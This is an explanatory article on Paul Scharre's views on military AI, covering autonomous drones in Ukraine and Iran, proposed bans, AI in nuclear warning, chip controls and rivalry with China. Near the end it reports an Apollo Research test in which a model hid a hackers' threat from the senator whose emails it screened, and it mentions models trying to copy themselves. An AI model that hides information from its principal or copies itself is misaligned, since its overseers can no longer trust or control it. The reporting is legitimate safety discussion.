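### His forecast, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Scharre gave 80,000 Hours a rough timetable.

| Years from late 2025 | What he expected |
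|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | More drones with slightly more autonomy, and a few isolated uses of autonomous weapons. Image recognition in wide use. Targeting information reaches artillery in minutes instead of hours. |
| 15 to 20 | Small swarms that scout or strike targets people have approved. Wider use of autonomous weapons. AI combines intelligence reports for commanders and suggests plans. |
| 30 to 40 | Something close to a battlefield singularity, with tactics too fast for people to manage. |

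He expected cyberspace to get there much sooner, because software already operates on computer networks and events there move at a pace closer to financial trading. He thought adoption would be the main obstacle for everything else. He pointed out that Air Force drone pilots sit on the ground in flight suits, while the Army, which doesn't care about pilots as an identity, was quicker to automate take-off and landing on nearly the same aircraft.

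The first isolated case may have come within nine months. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone guided by onboard AI appears to have killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Lawfare described these as possibly the first killings by a fully autonomous Russian weapon. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who wants a ban on such weapons, isn't convinced. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he noted that people had chosen the station and built the drone to look for gas tanks. The case seemed new to him because Russia had used such a drone, with a widely sold Nvidia chip, and because civilians had died.

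The case falls near the border by Scharre's definitions. He told Vox in *How the US might be using AI in Iran* (2026) that in Ukraine he saw a box the size of a cigarette packet that lets a small drone finish an attack after a person has locked it onto a target. With that device, a person picks the exact object. The Russian drone apparently found the tanks by itself, but only where someone had sent it.

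The war in Iran, which began in February 2026, suggests that Scharre's timetable was too slow. He had expected hours to become minutes within five to ten years. Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that AI cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds, the journalist Katrina Manson told Tech Policy Press. According to Georgia Tech (2026), American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, using Anthropic's Claude with Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help find and rank targets. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

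On the Odd Lots podcast in March 2026, he described language models that searched intelligence for patterns and helped match targets with available aircraft and bombs. Five months earlier he had said much of this work was 15 to 20 years away. That forecast was too cautious about software that advises people, probably because he expected armies to adopt it slowly. The Pentagon's Maven program was nearly ten years old by then, so much of that slow adoption had already happened. His forecast has held up better for swarms. The US Army flew one in an exercise at Fort Bragg in September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but an exercise is still far from regular use in combat.

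Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that humans make the final decision to strike, according to another Council on Foreign Relations discussion. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people work at once, and planners choose some targets long before a war, so this doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But it does show why Scharre worries that human approval could become a "rubber stamp", with little time to disagree. He mentioned that criticism to Vox when discussing Israel's use of AI in Gaza.

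The worst known mistake in Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab on 28 February, seems to have had another cause. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) gives Iran's count of at least 168 deaths. Investigators blamed outdated intelligence, according to GZERO Media. Scharre told Vox that if the wrong target is on the list, armed forces will "hit the wrong thing very precisely", and that AI won't necessarily fix this.

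In a Foreign Affairs essay that CNAS (2026) excerpted in June, Scharre also argued that the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and guided weapons. He returned to the theme in July in CNAS's *The End of American Military Dominance?* (2026). One reason, he had told 80,000 Hours, is that cheap drones and easily copied software help weaker forces most. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told Lawfare that this is only partly true of AI. Feldstein expects AI to spread quickly on drones and other devices, while complete targeting systems like Maven stay with a few capable militaries for now.

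### Would a ban work?

Scharre understands why people want to ban autonomous weapons but considers a ban "just not realistic" because no major military power supports one. Campaigners won treaties against landmines and cluster bombs in the friendlier years after the Cold War. He said that since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, anyone who wants to deny Ukrainians a useful weapon needs a very strong argument.

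Scharre would rather explore a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, leaving armies free to use them against tanks, ships and radars. A crew can climb out of a tank and run, he argues, but "You can't stop being a person." Armies also have less need for autonomous weapons that target people, since people can't outrun bullets and an operator usually has time to decide. He admitted Ukraine is an exception, because both sides hunt individual soldiers with drones and jam each other's signals. This is a serious weakness in his proposal, because the armies with most reason to break the rule would be the ones already fighting.

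The best-known reply to Scharre came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell helped make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt and kill people. Scharre criticised it in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, arguing that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such weapons to attack civilians and that defences would appear. Russell and three colleagues answered in the same magazine in early 2018. They wrote that a few people could launch enormous numbers of these drones because nobody has to supervise each one, which makes them a potential weapon of mass destruction. Scharre told Perry he agreed that such drones were possible with existing technology. He disagreed with Russell about how societies would respond.

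The war in Ukraine partly supports both Scharre and Russell. Soldiers hang nets over roads to catch drones, which is the kind of simple defence Scharre had in mind, but drones still cause a large share of the casualties. People steer most of those drones, so the war hasn't yet tested Russell's main worry.

Sparrow accepts that machines will make more and more decisions about targets "unless people band together to stop it". A treaty would be hard to write, since even Sparrow, who supports a ban, wasn't sure that the Zaporizhzhia drone was fully autonomous.

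### Would machines be more humane?

Other critics think Scharre's caution could lead to more deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers because they don't feel fear or anger. In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) make a blunter case for military AI that makes lethal decisions on its own. They say that moral objections should not limit its development and have a "dismal record" of stopping terrible weapons. They think governments do better at controlling a technology after it has spread.

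Scharre told 80,000 Hours that there was a "super strong argument" for AI reducing civilian deaths. In the Second World War, air forces wrecked whole cities to hit a factory or a bridge. Guided bombs have since made that unnecessary, and AI could continue the trend. But he rejects the idea that armies will inevitably build every weapon they can, and told Perry that countries have stepped back from chemical and biological weapons, with varying success.

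He also thinks the benefit depends on whether an army is trying to spare civilians. One that isn't could use AI to "commit atrocities faster", he told Vox. He doesn't believe robots will fight each other while people stay safe at home. Richard Gatling hoped his rapid-firing gun would save lives because armies would need fewer soldiers, but its successors, the machine guns of the First World War, helped kill enormous numbers of men.

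## What does he say about rivalry with China, nuclear weapons and the dangers of advanced AI?

Scharre expects armies to let machines choose some targets, but he wants people to make every decision to use a nuclear weapon. He would still allow some uses of AI in nuclear forces. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he called the case for them legitimate and spent most of his answer on which tasks AI should and shouldn't do.

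### AI and nuclear warning

Scharre thinks good automation could help with both sides of what nuclear planners call the "always/never" dilemma. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president or another lawful authority orders its use, and it must never go off by accident or on unauthorised orders. These aims conflict because every lock that stops a rogue officer is one more thing that could fail when a genuine order comes. A rival who suspects that orders might not get through may take more risks.

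It might also give leaders more time to think. When a warning system reports incoming missiles, leaders have minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles before the enemy destroys those missiles in their silos. Software that gathers and checks evidence faster would leave more of that time for the decision. Scharre also likes the idea of using image recognition to track mobile missile launchers.

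Scharre illustrates his main warning with a story from September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov knew the satellite system was new, and he didn't trust new technology. He also thought an attack with only five missiles made no sense. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing. He later put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50, but he told his superiors the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had registered sunlight glinting off clouds as missile launches. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to do.

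In the 1980s the Soviet Union also had a computer system called VRYAN, which estimated how likely an American surprise attack was. It used signs such as the stocks in American blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. Scharre thinks this sounds like an interesting use of automation. But the KGB judged its agents by the information they brought in, so the agents sent bogus reports and the system relied on bad data.

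Scharre thinks honest reporting would not fix a modern version. Nobody knows what the run-up to a surprise nuclear attack looks like, so engineers have nothing to train the system on and no way to measure its accuracy. If its output were a 70 percent chance of attack, officers would want to know why, and its explanation might not match the calculation that produced the number.

Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, objected that this describes old software better than today's language models. She argued that developers can train these models to be cautious, and that the models have a lot of information about what is at stake and how a strike would probably unfold. She asked whether one could have reasoned as Petrov did. "They might, maybe," Scharre said. "But how reliably would be the question." Rodriguez accepted that nobody can train or test a model on real nuclear wars, only on war games.

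Passing a test based on Petrov's case wouldn't prove much about a model, since the story is famous and probably in its training data. But Scharre's point about testing applies to people too. No officer has practised on a real surprise attack, and Petrov's good guess doesn't show that officers in general would guess well. Scharre's remaining argument is that people understand the moral stakes, as Petrov understood how many would die if he was wrong.

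Scharre would give AI a narrower job. When a warning came in, officers would ask it to make the best case that the alarm was false, for example because somebody had loaded a training tape, a country had launched a research rocket or a sensor was broken. Its designers would bias it towards innocent explanations, which people would then check. This avoids part of the data problem, because there have been many false alarms to learn from. He didn't discuss the drawback that the system would still produce reasons to wait during a real attack. It would therefore reduce the risk of a mistaken launch but make a response to a real attack somewhat less certain.

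He also suggested using a second AI, with a different algorithm and different training data, to check the first in high-risk uses. American warning officers already want evidence of a launch from two independent sources, such as satellites and radar.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 article on these opportunities and risks. They reported that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work at the Pentagon, though some nuclear work continued, such as protecting command networks from hackers. They updated the facts more than the argument. The main new development was that China had accepted human control over nuclear weapons, a step they had called for in 2024.

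AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it plays no part in launch decisions. Some analysts fear that drones, satellites and AI will find hidden missiles so well that one country could destroy another's arsenal in a first strike. Scharre thinks this extremely unlikely, since the attacker would have to locate nearly every submarine and missile truck at the same moment. But a government that feared such a strike might still build more weapons or launch early in a crisis. He believes this fear explains part of China's nuclear build-up. American analysts now want enough weapons to counter Russia and China together, which gives both countries a reason to build more. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

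### Agreements between rivals

Scharre long thought that human control of nuclear launches should be the easiest thing for rivals to agree on. He called it "a pretty low bar" in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, a Harvard International Review interview from before China changed its position, and said he had never heard a serious American analyst argue against it. But neither China nor Russia had publicly said the same, and he took their silence as a bad sign for more ambitious agreements.

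In September 2024 China declined to sign a non-binding text on keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons at a summit in Seoul, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, in Lima, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear talks of any kind for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the agreement "a good place to start" and said it did not come from a fear that either country was about to hand its weapons to AI, The Edge Singapore reported.

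Scharre wants Russia to join, so that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council support the principle. Britain and France have already made similar statements. He also wants the US military to work out what human control means in practice, because nobody is sure. The Lima statement covers the decision to use a weapon, but the computer in Petrov's bunker only reported that missiles were coming. A government could keep its promise and still rely on an AI warning system whose false alarm leads a frightened president to launch.

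He has no good answer to how anyone would check whether a person or a program makes a decision. Satellites can count missile silos, and submarines eventually have to come into port, but checking this would mean inspecting software and procedures in the most secret part of a country's armed forces. Inspectors would also learn where those systems were weak. He raised the same problem about conventional weapons in *AI and the Future of War*, a September 2022 episode of Jordan Schneider's podcast ChinaTalk, when he asked how anybody could prove reports that Russia had used an autonomous weapon in Ukraine.

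Scharre argues that some promises don't need checking because a country would keep them anyway. The United States would not automate its nuclear launches just because another country had. He compares this to biological weapons, which the United States has given up because the disease could spread back to its own people, even though other countries may have secret programmes. The argument works for weapons a country doesn't want, but it is much weaker for drones, since an army whose drones need human approval to attack might lose to one whose drones don't.

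In the meantime he favours confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals easier to predict, such as being more open about how countries review the legality of new weapons. In the Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare* (2024) he described permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. He said the United States gave this technology to its competitors because a Soviet bomb in the hands of a rogue commander would have endangered Americans too. For the same reason, he would like governments to look for AI safety methods worth sharing. He has also taken part in private talks on military AI with experts from rival countries. He calls them constructive and candid but gives no details, so outsiders can't judge what they achieved.

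Washington and Beijing have since moved towards his position. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Chinese government's account said that AI "must be kept under human control", which is broader than a commitment on nuclear weapons but also vaguer. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these steps as confidence-building measures and not arms control, since they restrain neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. There is less visible progress on nuclear weapons themselves. President Trump said in May that he had discussed "denuclearization" with Xi and received a very positive response, but China's foreign minister did not mention nuclear arms control afterwards, according to the Arms Control Association's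 *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

### Is there a race with China?

In November 2024 Scharre was a guest on the podcast of Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. His think tank said the episode, *Modern Battlegrounds* (2024), covered "the AI arms race with China", a phrase Scharre usually objects to. He told both the Carnegie Council and 80,000 Hours that AI takes up about 1 percent of the US defence budget, which he said was too little to be an arms race or even a priority.

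Scharre thinks the American and Chinese militaries are competing to adopt AI. In late 2025 he supposed that the gap between the leading American and Chinese labs was six to 12 months, and estimated that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier. A military that far behind gains nothing from its country's labs being a year ahead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, recorded in 2023, he gave the example of Britain, which had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan but fell behind in using aircraft carriers because of quarrels inside its military.

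Scharre says four things decide the contest: data, computing hardware, talent and institutions. He has changed his mind about data. By 2023 he was making the argument that William Carter had made in reply to him at the 2018 hearing, that American companies draw on users all over the world. He noted that Facebook and YouTube were each far larger than China's WeChat, and added that pictures of Chinese faces are no use for training an AI fighter pilot.

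Scharre considers talent a large American advantage. More than half of China's top computer science undergraduates go to the United States for graduate school, he said, and 90 percent of those who earn a doctorate there stay. In a talk summarised by NSI (2023), a research company, he acknowledged the risk of espionage, but he thinks cutting off this flow of people would be one of the worst mistakes the US government could make.

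He is less sure how China's military will use AI. People in Washington often tell him that an authoritarian government will automate faster because it distrusts its own people. He doesn't hear this from Chinese officers, who are sceptical of AI and talk of keeping people "above the loop", in a supervising role. He worries more that China's forces will cut corners on testing because they feel behind. If Xi orders a drone into service, they may deploy it regardless of its failure rate.

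### Chips as arms control

The clearest American lead is in hardware, and Scharre thinks it could partly substitute for an arms treaty. In 2022 he told Schneider that algorithms spread too easily to control, but the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies in friendly countries. Two years later he compared these chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Controlling those materials helped governments slow the spread of the bomb while sharing nuclear power.

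Training the most advanced AI takes tens of thousands of top chips. One manufacturer in Taiwan makes them, and it depends on technology from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. If those three countries work together, they can decide who gets the chips. The AI in a car or a watch doesn't need these chips, so Scharre estimated that controls on them would not affect 99 percent of AI uses.

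The comparison leaves out the bargain behind the nuclear rules. Most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. American chip controls offer China nothing and do not limit American companies at home. They may still prevent some people from getting dangerous systems, but Beijing has little reason to see them as anything other than an attempt to hold China back.

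In March 2023, five months after Washington restricted chip sales to China, Scharre said that without the hardware, "China simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability." Chinese companies have since competed, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put the best Chinese model about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The gap may be wider for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag in hacking ability among models that anyone can download.

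China never lost access completely, so this isn't a clean test of his forecast. By May 2026 Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip in controlled volumes with a 25 percent levy, according to The Next Web, although CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* described the sales as at an impasse. In November the Commerce Department moved to tighten controls with a rule on Chinese companies' remote access to restricted technology, CNAS reported. In 2023 Scharre supported limits on chipmaking equipment but had "some concerns" about limits on the chips themselves. By 2025 he was criticising moves to sell China more chips.

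Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that supporters of the controls expected AI to improve quickly as developers used more computing power. Kevin Xu, who writes the technology newsletter Interconnected, told Lawfare that Washington has spent too much effort keeping things from China and too little building its own industry. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, argues in The China Project's *U.S. policy on China tech and chips* that the policy might damage American security.

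Other critics question the idea of a race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are* that the two countries want very different things from AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different path partly to constraints on its industry and partly to government policy. Scharre is closer to these critics than the titles of his podcasts suggest, since he also thinks putting AI to use matters more than a short lead in developing it. His best argument for chip controls is therefore about safety. A few months' delay hardly changes a military balance, but it could give defenders time to prepare for a model that helps people make biological weapons.

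### From autonomous weapons to advanced AI

In 2020, Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute asked Scharre whether rules for autonomous weapons would help with the larger problem of AI alignment, the task of making powerful AI pursue what people intend. Perry also asked how countries would handle alignment if they couldn't agree on machines that kill. Scharre thought the process of working on the rules might matter more than the rules themselves, because diplomats, scientists and campaigners who have worked together once find it easier to do so again. The people campaigning against autonomous weapons had met through earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs. He did not consider autonomous weapons an existential risk, one that could end humanity or ruin its future, unless somebody connected them to nuclear launches, which he called "basically nuts".

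Events since then only partly support his view. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, have produced no treaty. As he told the Carnegie Council, they require every participant's consent. The progress on nuclear weapons and AI came from meetings between presidents, who had little help from that network.

Perry also asked whether AI itself was an existential risk. "I think it's a concern," Scharre said, adding that people in Washington seldom thought about it. He expected AI to become powerful while remaining quite unlike a human mind, and feared that people would miss the danger because they were looking for something like themselves. He wasn't worried about a machine becoming conscious. His example of the danger was malware that copies itself, gathers resources and adapts. Like a virus, it could do great harm without any goal that people would recognise.

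He kept using that example but became more worried about advanced AI. In 2022 he told Schneider that he disliked the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because it implies that human intelligence is the end point. By 2024 his top priority for international rules was the safety of the most capable systems, ahead of autonomous weapons. He wanted independent testers because the public had to take the companies' word that their models were safe.

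He was also struck by an experiment from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception. The researchers told a model that it was screening a senator's emails. In the scenario, hackers then threatened to publish the emails if the model told the senator. With the right prompting, the model hid the threat.

In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that it was "kind of bonkers" to deny that AGI could transform society within decades. He said things he had expected around 2040 were already happening. He now feared biological weapons most, because AI could help small groups make something that kills millions. He thought this unlikely but wouldn't estimate the probability. On malware, he said models sometimes tried to copy themselves and failed only because they weren't good enough at software engineering, at which they have improved a great deal since then.

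He could also see AI helping defenders, by finding flaws before attackers do and writing code with fewer flaws. But an attacker may release an unpredictable AI without caring what else it breaks, while a company will hesitate to run one on its own network.

Scharre is still unconvinced by stories in which an AI becomes superintelligent and then "magic happens", because factories and robots take time to build. He is also puzzled that colleagues who will plan in detail for a nuclear war with China tell him he has watched too many films when he describes an AI escaping from a laboratory. He heard the same joke about drone swarms 15 years earlier. Attitudes may be changing, since his think tank has now published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how AGI could shift power between the United States and China.
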